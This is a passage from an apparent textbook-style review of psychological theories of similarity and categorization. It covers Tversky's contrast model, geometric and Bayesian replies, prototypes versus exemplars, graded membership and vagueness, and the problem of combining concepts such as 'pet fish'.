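| R | 8 | 2 |
| M | 5 | 5 |

Suppose item Q matches item P in sourness and item R in greenness, while item M lies halfway between P and R and matches neither. By the triangle inequality, the route from P to R through Q is at least as long as the direct route. If distances add up along a straight line, which Tversky and Gati called segmental additivity, the direct route is as long as the route through M. So M cannot be further from both P and R than Q is. To test this, people need only say which of two pairs is more dissimilar.

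Tversky and Gati used house plants, parallelograms, schematic faces and histograms, and found that people judged things that differed on two separable dimensions to be more dissimilar than these assumptions allow. People seem to give extra weight to a match on one dimension. Setting *p* to 0.5 in the Minkowski formula reproduces the effect, putting P 6 from Q and 12 from M, but the formula then violates the triangle inequality. A defender of geometric models could instead give up segmental additivity. If we add the square roots of the differences without squaring the total, P is about 2.4 from Q and 3.5 from M, and the triangle inequality holds. However, distances then no longer add up along a line, so it becomes harder to say what lies between two things.

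Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, tested the axiom directly by assuming Shepard's law. If similarity is exp(−*d*), the triangle inequality becomes

similarity(*a*, *c*) ≥ similarity(*a*, *b*) × similarity(*b*, *c*)

Yearsley and colleagues recruited 431 people online to rate the similarity of pairs from 19 sets of three countries or 21 sets of three other things, and rescaled the ratings from 1–9 to 0–1. Random ratings would violate the triangle inequality a quarter of the time. Participants' ratings violated it significantly more often than that for four of the country sets and ten of the others. The rate was 41.4% for Jamaica, Cuba and Russia, and 59.4% for razor, knife and fork. When they left out ratings that made a violation impossible, the overall result for countries was no longer significant, but the result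 for other things remained strong.

Their rescaling weakens this evidence because it converts a rating of 1 into a similarity of zero, which under Shepard's law would require an infinite distance. Someone who gave Jamaica and Russia a 1 would therefore violate the inequality by giving each of the other pairs as little as a 2. About a third of the possible combinations of ratings that count as violations are of this kind, and people would naturally give the lowest rating to a pair chosen for being dissimilar.

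### The contrast model

Tversky's alternative compares sets of features. If *A* and *B* are the features of things *a* and *b*, then

*S*(*a*, *b*) = θ*f*(*A* ∩ *B*) − α*f*(*A* − *B*) − β*f*(*B* − *A*)

Here *A* ∩ *B* is the set of features that *a* and *b* share, *A* − *B* the features that only *a* has, and *B* − *A* the features that only *b* has. The function *f* measures how salient a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. Tversky called this the contrast model. He derived it from assumptions about the order of similarity judgements. The simplest is that similarity rises when two things gain a shared feature or lose a distinctive one.

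The model gives asymmetric results if people attend more to the thing they are describing than to the thing they compare it with, so that α is greater than β. Suppose that North Korea and China share features with a total salience of 4, that North Korea has distinctive features worth 2, and that China, about which people know more, has distinctive features worth 6. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25 (all these numbers are invented), we get:

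| Comparison | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea to China | 4 − 0.5 × 2 − 0.25 × 6 | 1.5 |
| China to North Korea | 4 − 0.5 × 6 − 0.25 × 2 | 0.5 |

China's many distinctive features reduce similarity more when China is the subject. If someone asks how similar the two countries are to each other, neither is the subject, so α should equal β and the asymmetry should disappear.

The formula also includes a distance as a special case. If θ is zero and α and β are both 1, it measures dissimilarity by adding up the features that only one of the two things has, and this sum satisfies all three axioms.

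Tversky tested the model on twelve vehicles. Forty people listed the vehicles' features, and 48 others rated how similar the vehicles were. Counting shared and distinctive features gave a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings, and the correlation rose to 0.87 when he weighted each feature by how many people had mentioned it. This is a good result because he set the weights without using the similarity ratings.

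Giving two things the same value on a new dimension doesn't change the distance between them, but Gati and Tversky found in *Representations of qualitative and quantitative dimensions* that it made figures seem more similar. The weight on shared features explains this increase in similarity, which distance cannot.

Tversky's model also explains why similarity and difference are not always opposites. In one experiment, 67% of students thought that West and East Germany were more similar to each other than Ceylon and Nepal were, while 70% of another group thought that they were more different. Tversky argued that people knew many shared and many distinctive features of the two Germanys, and gave more weight to the shared ones when judging similarity.

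The salience of a feature can also change with the things being compared. Tversky asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria:

| Choices | Sweden | Hungary | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, Hungary, Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Sweden, Hungary, Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

He proposed that people give more weight to features that divide the choices into groups. With Poland present, Sweden and Austria could be grouped apart from the two communist countries, but with Norway present, Sweden could be grouped with Norway. The effect persisted when people ranked the choices, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that Norway took votes from Sweden. The two together received 40%, which fits that explanation, but vote-splitting should not change whether someone ranks Sweden above Hungary.

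### The geometric replies

The psychologist Carol Krumhansl replied in 1978 that similarity depends on how crowded a region of the space is, as well as on distance. In her model, the dissimilarity of *a* to *b* is

*d*′(*a*, *b*) = *d*(*a*, *b*) + α*D*(*a*) + β*D*(*b*)

where *D* is the density of other things around each point. If α is greater than β and China lies in the more crowded region, North Korea is more similar to China than the reverse. Minimality can fail too, because *d*′(*a*, *a*) depends on the density around *a*. Krumhansl thus kept an ordinary distance in the model but accepted that judgements do not measure it directly. It is also unclear why density should follow prominence. China might well have few near neighbours in a space of countries because it is so large.

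Density cannot explain violations of the triangle inequality, because a route through *b* includes the density around *b* twice, which only makes the route longer. To explain these violations, Krumhansl suggested that people sometimes compare things in a smaller space containing only the dimensions those things share. Yearsley and colleagues object that her model does not specify when people do this or which dimensions they keep.

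Robert Nosofsky argued in 1991 that asymmetries in the data may come from biases towards individual stimuli, so similarity itself need not be asymmetric. Someone might be more inclined to answer "China" whatever the question, perhaps because China comes to mind more easily. A model can then keep similarity symmetric and add one bias for the item in each position.

This reply is stronger than it may look, because we can rewrite the contrast model in the same form. If the salience of a set is the sum of the salience of its features, then *f*(*A* − *B*) = *f*(*A*) − *f*(*A* ∩ *B*), and

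*S*(*a*, *b*) = (θ + α + β)*f*(*A* ∩ *B*) − α*f*(*A*) − β*f*(*B*)

The first term is symmetric, and each of the others depends on only one of the two things. For North Korea and China, the first term is 7 in both directions. The other two subtract 5.5 in one direction and 6.5 in the other, giving 1.5 and 0.5 as before. Asymmetric ratings therefore can't show whether people compare features or distances, although they rule out distance alone. *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (2023) offers an index for checking whether data are consistent with symmetry before fitting a model that assumes it.

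Mikael Johannesson, a cognitive scientist at Lund, gave each thing a single prominence value and let the asymmetry between two things depend on the ratio of their values. This is simpler than using separate biases for the two positions, but it is closer to Tversky's contrast model, because prominence is not one of a thing's coordinates and plays the same role as the overall salience *f*(*A*) in that model.

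The most flexible reply is to let the weights of the dimensions change between comparisons, as we did when we reduced the weight of greenness to classify the unripe lemon. Suppose that Jamaica and Cuba have the same position on a geography dimension and differ by 10 on a politics dimension, while Cuba and Russia have the same politics and differ by 10 on geography. If people give a weight of only 0.1 to the dimension on which each pair differs, the countries in each pair are 1 apart. Jamaica and Russia differ by 10 on both dimensions, and with a weight of 0.5 on each they are 10 apart. Since 10 is more than 1 + 1, the triangle inequality fails, even though each comparison uses an ordinary distance.

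If we accept this reply, no single distance holds across comparisons, and we can choose the weights after seeing the results, as we did for the unripe lemon. Yearsley and colleagues make the same criticism of the contrast model, which is fair because θ, α, β and *f* can all vary with the task.

Some researchers prefer a model borrowed from the mathematics of quantum theory, which represents things by directions or larger subspaces and compares them by angle, much as cosine similarity does in neural networks. In the simplest version, the similarity of two directions is the square of the cosine of the angle between them. If the directions for Jamaica and Russia are at right angles, with Cuba halfway between them, Jamaica and Russia have a similarity of 0, while each has a similarity of 0.5 to Cuba. The multiplicative inequality requires the similarity of Jamaica and Russia to be at least the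 product of their similarities to Cuba, which is 0.25, so the inequality fails. A geometric model therefore need not measure similarity by distance. But researchers cannot yet derive these representations from similarity data, so the model has not passed a stricter test than its rivals.

### A Bayesian account

Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths showed in 2001 that one calculation can produce forms of both Shepard's law and Tversky's rule. They kept Shepard's idea that a learner is trying to work out how far a property extends, but allowed the possible answers to be any sets of things, whether or not those sets are regions of a space. Each possible set *h* is a hypothesis. When the learner finds that *x* has the property, the probability that *y* has it too is

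*P*(*y* has it | *x* has it) = sum of *P*(*h* | *x*) over every *h* that contains both *x* and *y*

Bayes's rule makes *P*(*h* | *x*) proportional to the prior probability of *h* times the probability of seeing *x* if *h* is correct. If examples are drawn at random from the correct set, that probability is 1 divided by the size of the set, so smaller sets gain more support.

Suppose we learn that an unripe lemon contains a certain oil. We consider four hypotheses and give "lemons" twice the prior weight of the others, because we expect fruits of one kind to have the same chemistry:

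| Which fruits contain the oil? | Prior weight | Number of kinds covered | Weight after the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemons, ripe or unripe | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Green citrus (unripe lemon, lime) | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Sour citrus (both lemons, lime) | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| All citrus | 1 | 4 | 1/4 |

The probability for each fruit is the sum of the weights of the hypotheses that include it, divided by the total weight of all the hypotheses. This gives 0.76 for the ripe lemon, 0.52 for the lime and 0.12 for the orange. With equal priors, the ripe lemon and the lime would both have a probability of 0.68.

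If the hypotheses are intervals on a dimension, the same sum gives Shepard's exponential curve. If we treat each hypothesis as a feature that its members share, the sum becomes

*f*(*X* ∩ *Y*) / (*f*(*X* ∩ *Y*) + *f*(*X* − *Y*))

which is a version of Tversky's ratio model. He had proposed this as an alternative to the contrast model, with shared features divided by shared and distinctive features together. In the Bayesian version, the distinctive features of *x* count fully and those of *y* don't count, so it can be asymmetric. In our example, every hypothesis that covers the lime also covers the unripe lemon, so generalizing from lime to unripe lemon has a probability of 1, compared with 0.52 the other way.

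The preference for small sets gives a reason for Tversky's decision in the vehicle study to divide the weight of a shared feature by the number of vehicles that had it. It also explains how generalization should change with experience, which Shepard's original formula for a single example could not do. As Shepard and Kannappan had already noted, a learner who finds out which other stimuli have a property can narrow down the region.

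This account makes the choice between features and distance less important, because either can supply the hypotheses. It does not fully derive Tversky's rule, because the contrast model lets α and β vary with the task, whereas the Bayesian sum fixes them at 1 and 0. The account also explains how people ought to generalize, but someone rating how similar North Korea is to China may not be making an inference at all.

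### Aligning frames

Neither points nor feature sets represent how the parts of a thing relate to one another, which Hahn et al. (2003) consider a fundamental limitation. They propose measuring similarity by how easily one representation can be transformed into the other. If concepts are frames, people may instead match up the attributes of two things before comparing their values.

Markman and Gentner (1993), in *Splitting the Differences*, call this matching structural alignment and distinguish two kinds of difference. A yellow lemon and a green lime have an alignable difference, because both have a COLOUR and the values differ. A lemon and a motorcycle have a nonalignable difference, because the motorcycle has an engine and nothing in the frame for *lemon* corresponds to it. On a feature list, "yellow" and "has an engine" are both just features that one thing has and the other lacks.

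Markman and Gentner asked people to list what pairs of things had in common and how they differed. Pairs with more in common also tended to have more alignable differences. We would expect this if people find such differences by first matching the structure of the two things, but it would be odd if they simply subtracted one set of features from another. Markman and Gentner later found that alignable differences lowered similarity ratings more than nonalignable ones did.

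Alignment can also change which parts people match. In another of their experiments, one picture showed a woman receiving food and a second showed a woman giving food to a squirrel. People had to say what in the second picture went with the first woman. They could choose the other woman, who looked similar, or the squirrel, which had the same role of receiving food. They chose the squirrel more often if they had first rated how similar the pictures were. Comparing the pictures seems to have drawn their attention to the roles.

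*Similarity involving attributes and relations* gives further evidence that relations and simple properties affect similarity judgments differently. People compared a standard with two items, one that shared relations with it and one that shared properties. They tended to choose the relational match as more similar to the standard, and also as more different from it. Tversky could explain such a reversal by changing the weight of shared features, but only a representation that distinguishes relations from other features can explain why relations have this effect.

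The alignment results are good evidence that people use some of the structure that frames describe, but frames still need ordered scales to measure how different yellow is from green.

### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that calling two things similar means almost nothing unless the speaker specifies in what respect. At an airport, a spectator may group the luggage by shape and colour, a pilot by weight, and a passenger by owner or destination, and none of these groupings is the uniquely correct one.

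Goodman also argued that counting shared properties cannot settle how similar two things are. If every set of things defines a property, then our four fruits give 16 properties, one for each possible set of them, including the empty set. Any two of the fruits are both in exactly four of these sets, so the ripe and unripe lemons share as many properties as the lime and the orange.

A feature list avoids this only by leaving most properties out or giving them little weight. Tversky says that before making a comparison, people extract a short list of relevant features from everything they know. His experiments on Austria help explain how the weights change, but his formula applies only after the features have been extracted. He acknowledges that any test of his axioms also tests the features researchers have assumed.

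A conceptual space specifies the respects in which things are compared through its dimensions and their weights. Kaipainen and Hautamäki (2015), in *A Perspectivist Approach to Conceptual Spaces*, treat Goodman's point as a reason to make this choice explicit. They define a perspective as a list of weights, one for each dimension, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (counted in full). In their example, seven animals have scores for number of legs, hair, weight, intelligence and speed. A human is identical to an elephant if only hair counts, and to a gorilla and a crow if only legs count. Both judgements are definite once the weights are stated, but the model takes a viewer's interests as given and does not predict them. Innate dimensions, such as those of colour, narrow the choice of respects more for perception than for countries or fruit oils.

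In the Bayesian account, the prior probabilities determine which similarities matter. We got a higher probability for the ripe lemon than for the lime because we had decided that kinds matter more than colours for the chemistry of fruit. That is a substantive belief about fruit, and a different property, such as being hard to see among leaves, would need different priors.

In a frame model, comparing two things supplies some of the respects in which they are similar. Murphy and Medin had complained that there is no unique answer to how similar two things are, because weights vary with context and task. *Respects for Similarity* replies that the process of comparing two particular things limits which respects people can choose. Aligning a lemon with a lime brings out colour and sourness, while aligning it with a tennis ball brings out shape and size. Listeners can therefore often infer the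 respect from the two things named, though Goodman would still be right that a bare statement of similarity leaves it unstated. They can infer only respects that their frames already contain, so someone whose frame for fruit lacks RIPENESS could not find the respect that best explains why a green lemon is like a yellow one.

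## Category membership, typicality and vague boundaries

Similarity comes in degrees, but category membership often seems to be yes or no. An ostrich resembles a typical bird much less than a robin does, yet it is just as much a bird. A similarity-based model therefore has to explain both why some members seem better examples than others and how people decide what belongs to the category.

### Family resemblance

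The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that the things a word covers may be related like the members of a family, who share noses, eye colours and hair in various combinations without all sharing any one feature. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) tested whether this could explain typicality. They took 20 items from each of six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing), for which Rosch already had typicality ratings. Among the fruit, orange ranked as the most typical, lemon thirteenth and olive last. Four hundred students each listed the attributes of six items, spending a minute and a half on each item.

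Rosch and Mervis gave each attribute a weight from 1 to 20, equal to the number of items in the category that had it. An item's family-resemblance score was the sum of the weights of its attributes. The rank correlation between these scores and typicality ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons.

Rosch and Mervis found hardly any attributes that applied to a whole category. Four of the six categories had one attribute that was true of all 20 items, and the other two had none. "You eat it" was true of every fruit, but also of bread. The five most typical fruits shared 16 attributes, while the five least typical shared none. Rosch and Mervis thought this explained why people feel sure a category has common features even when they can't name any, since people are probably thinking of its best examples.

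These counts are a problem for definitions, although people may know defining features that they did not list. They do not help us choose between a weighted list and a space. To see why, let *f*ₖ(*x*) be 1 if item *x* has attribute *k* and 0 if it does not. The weight of attribute *k* is then the sum of *f*ₖ(*y*) over all the items *y* in the category, and

score(*x*) = Σₖ *f*ₖ(*x*) Σ_y *f*ₖ(*y*) = Σ_y (number of attributes that *x* and *y* share)

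So the weighted sum of an item's features is also its total similarity to the members of the category, if we measure similarity by counting shared attributes. We can also treat each attribute as a dimension on which an item is at 0 or 1. If **m** is the average of the *n* items in the category, then

|**x** − **m**|² = (number of attributes of *x*) − (2/*n*) × score(*x*) + |**m**|²

Rosch and Mervis found that the items in a category had roughly equal numbers of attributes, and |**m**|² is the same for every item. An item with a higher score is therefore closer to the average, which is the prototype in a conceptual space.

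One of their experiments with artificial categories makes this easy to check. Students learned to tell six strings of letters from six others that had no letters in common with them. Here is an example of one such category, with the letters in an order that shows its structure (the students saw them scrambled):

| Strings | Family-resemblance score | Distance from the average | Mean errors in learning | Response time after practice |
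|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHMQB, HMQBL | 21 | 1.03 | 2.8 | 560 ms |
| XPHMQ, MQBLF | 19 | 1.31 | 4.4 | 617 ms |
| JXPHM, QBLFS | 15 | 1.75 | 5.5 | 692 ms |

Students learned the central strings with fewer errors, recognized them faster and ranked them as better examples, as both the family resemblance score and the distance from the centre predict. The two measures also agree for everyday categories when the space is built from people's judgements. Rosch and Mervis had 15 people per category rate the similarity of every pair of items in five of the categories, then used multidimensional scaling to turn the ratings into positions. Items with more family resemblance lay closer to the centre, with correlations from 0.89 to 0.95.

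Typicality also depends on neighbouring categories. The more attributes a pictured chair shared with sofas, stools or cushions, the less typical it seemed (a correlation of −0.67), and the correlation was stronger for cars (−0.86). A feature list can subtract points for shared attributes, and a conceptual space can include the distance to the nearest other prototype, so this result does not distinguish between the two models either.

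### Typicality without partial membership

Differences in typicality alone do not show that a concept lacks a definition. In 1983 Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rated 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, although everyone who knows the definition agrees that both are simply odd. Defenders of definitions can argue that a concept could have a definition that settles membership and a separate set of typical features that helps people identify members quickly. This argument is convincing for odd numbers, but less so for furniture, for which nobody has found a definition.

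We can't read degrees of membership directly from typicality. Osherson and Smith observed in 1981 that crimson is less typically red than scarlet, though both are fully red, and *Measuring Graded Membership* (Douven, Wenmackers and colleagues, 2017) repeats the observation.

A weighted feature list can separate membership from typicality by counting an item as a member if its total reaches a threshold and as more typical the higher its total is. On our earlier list for *lemon*, the ripe fruit scored 6 and the unripe one 4. With a threshold of 4, both are lemons, but the ripe one is more typical. In a conceptual space, the region determines membership and the distance from its centre determines typicality. A frame can record that an ostrich is a bird while replacing the default "flies" with "runs". This also separates membership from typicality, but the is-a link from *ostrich* to *bird* states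 the membership without explaining it.

If a single scale determines both membership and typicality, every member must score higher than every non-member. But if someone thinks a bat resembles a typical bird more than a penguin does, no threshold can include the penguin and exclude the bat. A theorist could give feathers more weight for membership than for typicality, but the concept would then need two sets of weights.

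### Prototypes and remembered examples

A person might have no prototype at all and compare each new fruit with the individual fruits they remember. Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model, which he published in 1986, is the best-known theory of this kind. It calls the remembered examples exemplars and adds up their similarity to the new item *x*:

*S*(*x*, *A*) = sum of exp(−*k* *d*(*x*, *y*)) over every remembered example *y* of category *A*

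This is Shepard's curve applied to each memory in turn, with a weight for each dimension in the distance *d*. (The full model can also raise *d* to a power.) The probability of choosing category *A* over category *B* is

*P*(*A*) = *b* *S*(*x*, *A*) / (*b* *S*(*x*, *A*) + (1 − *b*) *S*(*x*, *B*))

where *b* is a bias towards answering *A*.

Suppose a shopper remembers one ripe lemon, one lime and one orange, with the ratings in our table. With *k* = 0.2, equal weights and no bias, the model gives our unripe lemon a probability of 0.55 of being a lime and 0.37 of being a lemon. If the shopper also remembers one green lemon, rated 8 for greenness, 8 for sourness and 5 for size, the probability of "lemon" rises to 0.66, with no change to the weight of greenness.

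A prototype model would give the same answer. The shopper's two lemons have an average greenness of 5, which is 2 from the unripe lemon, while the lime is 3 away. But the models differ on which lemon is most typical. In a prototype model, the most typical lemon is the half-green one at the average, which the shopper has never seen. In the exemplar model, the ripe lemon is more typical than the half-green one, because its total similarity to the remembered lemons is 1.30, compared with 1.10.

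Prototype and exemplar models disagree most sharply when two categories have the same average. Suppose category *A* contains a fruit that is both green and sour and one that is neither, while category *B* contains a fruit that is only green and one that is only sour. Both averages lie in the middle, so comparing distances to the prototypes cannot separate the categories, and a weighted sum fails too, as we have seen. Let *s* be the similarity of two fruits that differ on one scale. With city-block distance, two fruits that differ on both scales have similarity *s*². Each member of *A* then has a total similarity of 1 + *s*² to its own category and 2*s* to the other. The difference is (1 − *s*)², which is positive whenever *s* is less than 1, so the exemplar model always favours the right category.

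In 1961 Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins found that people learned an either-but-not-both rule for eight figures more easily than a category whose members had at least two of three typical values. This counts against prototypes as the only way of learning categories, but it is weaker evidence for exemplars, because people may have worked out the rule. The either-but-not-both category is also a problem for convexity, since its members lie at opposite corners of the space, though Gärdenfors could answer that it is not a natural concept.

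The main evidence for prototypes is that people often classify a prototype well even if they have never seen it. Nosofsky and Johansen reply that a prototype can be fairly similar to many remembered examples, whereas an example from training may be highly similar only to itself. The prototype can therefore have the largest total similarity to the remembered examples even if no one has stored it. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* also explores whether total similarity can explain typicality ratings. The family-resemblance score is a total of this kind, so the ratings that Rosch and Mervis collected cannot be used to decide between prototypes and exemplars.

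Exemplars make the model flexible, perhaps too flexible. Douven and colleagues count seven parameters that would need fitting before the model could be applied to their colour data. The dispute is also more about what people store than about its format, because a memory of one lemon can be a list of features, a filled-in frame or a point in a conceptual space.

### Properties that go together

The family-resemblance score does not take into account which attributes occur together. Rosch and Mervis designed it this way to see how far separate attributes could explain typicality. But by the late 1980s, according to Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson, the consensus among psychologists was that categories were organized around characteristic properties or clusters of correlated attributes. In 1984, Barbara Malt and Edward Smith had found that many pairs of properties in everyday categories were correlated.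 For example, small birds are more likely to sing than large ones.

A model that sums independent features cannot rate both small songbirds and large silent birds above the less usual small silent birds and large songbirds, whatever weights it gives "small" and "sings". For the same reason, it cannot define a category whose members have either both of two features or neither.

We could add "small and sings" to the feature list, but a list of 30 features has 435 possible pairs. A frame needs one constraint between SIZE and SONG, and a conceptual space can use a region made of two overlapping boxes, as for ripe and unripe lemons. An exemplar model needs no addition, because someone who remembers small birds that sing and large birds that don't will find a large songbird less similar to those memories, for the reason we saw with categories *A* and *B*.

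Correlations between properties seem to matter more for natural kinds than for artefacts. McRae (1992), in *Correlated Properties in Artifact and Natural Kind Concepts*, studied priming, in which people respond faster to a word that follows a related one. The number of separate properties that two concepts shared predicted the effect for artefacts, while the overlap in correlated pairs of properties predicted it for natural kinds. Natural kinds also had a higher proportion of correlated properties. This fits Hampton's finding that features combine additively for artefacts but interact for biological kinds.

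### Borderline cases

Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, calls a concept vague if its category has no clear boundary, as with *tall*. Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg showed in *Natural categories* (1978) that many nouns are vague too. Thirty students judged, in two separate sessions, whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, but they disagreed about items such as bookends, and often changed their own answers between sessions.

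The study concludes that natural categories are fuzzy sets, to which things can belong by degrees. But the data also fit a sharp threshold that moves. Hampton points out that when an item lies close to the criterion, small changes in the criterion or in the feature weights will change whether the item counts as a member. A yellow, medium-sized fruit that is not sour scores 3 on our list for *lemon*. Someone whose threshold varied between 2 and 4 from day to day would sometimes accept this fruit and sometimes reject it, but would never reject either lemon.

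Hampton's threshold model turns this into a formula. Let *S* be an item's similarity to the prototype, *L* and *H* the lower and upper limits of the doubtful range, and *T* the point midway between them. As Douven and colleagues state it, the degree of membership *M* is:

- 0 if *S* ≤ *L*;
- 2((*S* − *L*)/(*H* − *L*))² if *L* < *S* ≤ *T*;
- 1 − 2((*H* − *S*)/(*H* − *L*))² if *T* < *S* ≤ *H*;
- 1 if *S* > *H*.

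With *L* = 2 and *H* = 4, both lemons have a membership of 1, even though their totals differ, and the yellow fruit has a membership of 0.5. The curve is flat where it meets 0 and 1, which helps to explain why people notice no sudden change from clear cases to doubtful ones.

### A thick boundary between blue and green

The threshold model leaves the origin of *L* and *H* unexplained. Conceptual spaces have a different problem, which is that the boundary between two Voronoi cells has no thickness. Almost any slight change to a borderline shade would therefore make it definitely blue or definitely green, but we can easily imagine a borderline blue-green surrounded by other borderline shades.

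In 1995, Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee proposed a way to measure the degree to which something belongs to a category. They considered the different ways of dividing the doubtful cases into members and non-members, allowing only divisions consistent with similarity. For example, if a division includes one person among the adults, it must also include anyone who is more adult. Something's degree of membership is the proportion of these divisions that include it. Kamp and Partee admitted that this does not give a unique number when there are infinitely many divisions.

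Decock and Douven, in *What is Graded Membership?*, combined this idea with conceptual spaces. They assume that a category has a region of equally typical cases, since no single shade is the best red. Picking one point from each typical region gives a Voronoi partition of the space. Other picks give slightly different partitions, and together their boundaries form a thick band. The degree to which a shade is blue is the proportion of partitions that classify it as blue.

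Suppose that typical lemons have a greenness from 1 to 3 and typical limes from 7 to 9, and consider only this scale. The boundary lies halfway between the two points we pick, so it can be anywhere from 4 to 6. If all picks within each range are equally likely, the results are:

| Greenness | Proportion of partitions that count the fruit as a lemon |
|---|---|
| 4 or less | 1 |
| 4.5 | 0.875 |
| 5 | 0.5 |
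| 5.5 | 0.125 |
| 6 or more | 0 |

This is exactly Hampton's curve, with a doubtful range from 4 to 6. At least on one dimension with typical ranges of equal width, the account therefore derives from the typical cases what the threshold model has to assume.

Douven and colleagues tested the account on blue and green in a series of online experiments. In the first, 252 people clicked on typical blues and greens in pictures of slices through the range of screen colours. For each colour, the researchers kept the half of the clicks nearest the middle of the group and sampled 144 shades from them. In the second experiment, 290 people picked the most typical shades from grids of these samples. The researchers then drew 1,000 points from the typical region for each colour. Pairing every blue point with every green point gave a million partitions.

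The same 290 people also saw patches from two of three series, each of which ran from blue to green in 14 steps, and had to call each patch "blue" or "green". The researchers took the proportion who said "blue" as the degree of blueness. They then compared the patch number at which blueness fell to a half, and how steeply it fell there:

| Series | Midpoint, predicted | Midpoint, observed | Slope, predicted | Slope, observed |
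|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.16 | 9.67 | −0.46 | −0.44 |
| 2 | 11.82 | 10.79 | −0.36 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 7.38 | 8.30 | −1.02 | −0.51 |

The model predicts the midpoints in the right order, which is impressive given that none of its parameters were fitted to the answers. The fit is worse for the third series, whose observed slope is only half as steep as predicted. That series spans about twice the distance of the other two, and the researchers suggest that colour space may be Euclidean only over short distances.

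They also argue that the account can distinguish the first two series, which lie close together. Each prediction matches the answers for its own series better than it matches the answers for the others. However, the prediction for the first series fits the second series' answers better (a total squared error of 0.12) than the prediction for the second series does (0.29). The account clearly locates the boundary region, but these data are weak evidence that it can make such fine distinctions.

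Another difficulty is that the proportion of people who said "blue" would fall gradually even if each person had a sharp boundary in a slightly different place, so it may not measure degree of membership. In a third experiment, 254 people judged the patches, mostly by positioning a slider, which is closer to asking each person for a degree. The slider answers gave flatter curves that matched the predictions less well. Douven and colleagues point out that people avoid the ends of scales, and that averaging graded answers from people with different midpoints flattens the curve further. Both explanations are plausible, but the best fit still comes from the task in which individuals could not express a degree.

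Douven applied the account to a space of shapes in *Vagueness, graded membership, and conceptual spaces* (2016). The account is harder to apply to adjectives. *Typicality and graded membership in dimensional adjectives* (2018) notes that words such as "tall" and "expensive" have no upper bound to serve as a reference point, so it is less clear where their typical cases lie.

Overlapping categories are a more serious obstacle. Every partition assigns a thing to one category, so its degrees of membership in contrasting categories cannot add up to more than 1. Hampton and colleagues found that the sum tended to exceed 1 for artefacts, which suggests that the categories overlap. For biological kinds it tended to be less than 1, as though there were gaps between the categories. Adding a third category to the partitions could explain a gap but not an overlap.

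### Raccoons, skunks and causes

Some critics doubt that similarity determines membership. *Similarity-Based Categorization and Fuzziness of Natural Categories* contrasts prototype and exemplar models with accounts on which people categorize by something more like a rule or a theory. In an example from Lance Rips (1989), people who imagine a round object three inches across judge it more similar to a quarter than to a pizza, but more likely to be a pizza, because quarters come in only one size. This is a strong objection to basing membership on distance from a prototype. A conceptual space can handle the example by making the region for *quarter* very narrow on the size dimension, and a frame can do so by fixing the value of DIAMETER.

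Frank Keil's experiments on transformed animals, published in 1989, are harder to answer. He told children about a raccoon that doctors had dyed and operated on until it looked and smelled like a skunk. The youngest children tended to say it was now a skunk, while older children said it was still a raccoon. When the story was about a coffeepot made into a bird feeder, children of all ages accepted that it had become a bird feeder. Many psychologists take this as evidence of essentialism, the belief that an animal has a hidden nature that makes it what it is and causes its appearance.

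A defender of similarity can include origins and internal organs among the features. If "has raccoon parents" has enough weight, a feature list will classify Keil's animal correctly. A conceptual space could add distance on a family tree. These additions give the right answer but do not explain why parents count for more than fur. They also make the concept partly circular, since someone has to recognize the parents as raccoons.

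A frame can do somewhat better if its constraints have a causal direction. In such a frame for *raccoon*, PARENTS determines INNER NATURE, and INNER NATURE normally determines APPEARANCE. Surgery changes only the value of APPEARANCE. The value of INNER NATURE can be unknown as long as the frame requires it to be the same for all raccoons, so a child can believe that raccoons have a hidden nature without having any idea what it is.

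Causal direction also explains why appearance is usually good evidence but sometimes stops being so. Limes are always green, but lemons are green only when unripe. If a crate holds equal numbers of lemons and limes, and a tenth of each are unripe, the probability that a green fruit from it is a lemon is 1/11. If we then learn that the fruit is unripe, the probability rises to 1/2, because either fruit would be green when unripe and the colour no longer favours lime.

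Barsalou's constraints and Petersen's functions do not include causal direction, so adding it extends the frame model. The extension also depends on what people believe about causes, which the frame format does not specify. A theorist has to give *coffeepot* a different frame, in which the purpose an object was made for determines what it is, and then explain how a young child learns which kind of frame to use.

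## Combining concepts and converting one model into another

People who have never seen a striped apple can still say which of two drawings shows a better example of one. They understand so many new phrases like this that they cannot have stored a separate concept for each, so they must work out at least some from concepts they already have. Combination is a harder test of a model's structure than sorting because understanding "striped apple" requires changing some of what people know about apples and leaving the rest alone. A model can do that only if it records what each piece of knowledge is about.

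A plain feature list fails this test. If we add "green" to "yellow, sour, medium-sized", the list contains both colours, and nothing on it indicates that "green" should replace "yellow" rather than "sour".

### Pet fish and polka-dot zebras

In 1981 the psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith argued that prototypes do not combine as concepts must. Lieto, Chella and Frixione (2017), in *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures*, use *pet fish* to illustrate the problem. A typical pet is warm and furry and a typical fish is greyish, but a typical pet fish is none of these. Thagard (1984), in *Rules For Conceptual Combination*, gives "striped apple" and "brown cow" as other phrases that were supposed to cause the same problem, and proposes rules for combining prototypes in response.

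Osherson and Smith aimed their argument at fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. Lieto and colleagues illustrate it with a polka-dot zebra named Pina. She is a poor example of a zebra but an excellent example of a polka-dot zebra, so "Pina is a zebra" might have a value of 0.2 and "Pina is a polka-dot zebra" a value of 0.97. The simplest fuzzy logic gives "*A* and *B*" the lower of their two values. If a polka-dot zebra is a zebra and a polka-dot thing, Pina's value as a polka-dot zebra cannot exceed 0.2. Other fuzzy logics calculate the value differently, but none of them allows a conjunction to be truer than any of its parts. Lieto and colleagues conclude that representations based on logic are unlikely to accommodate typicality.
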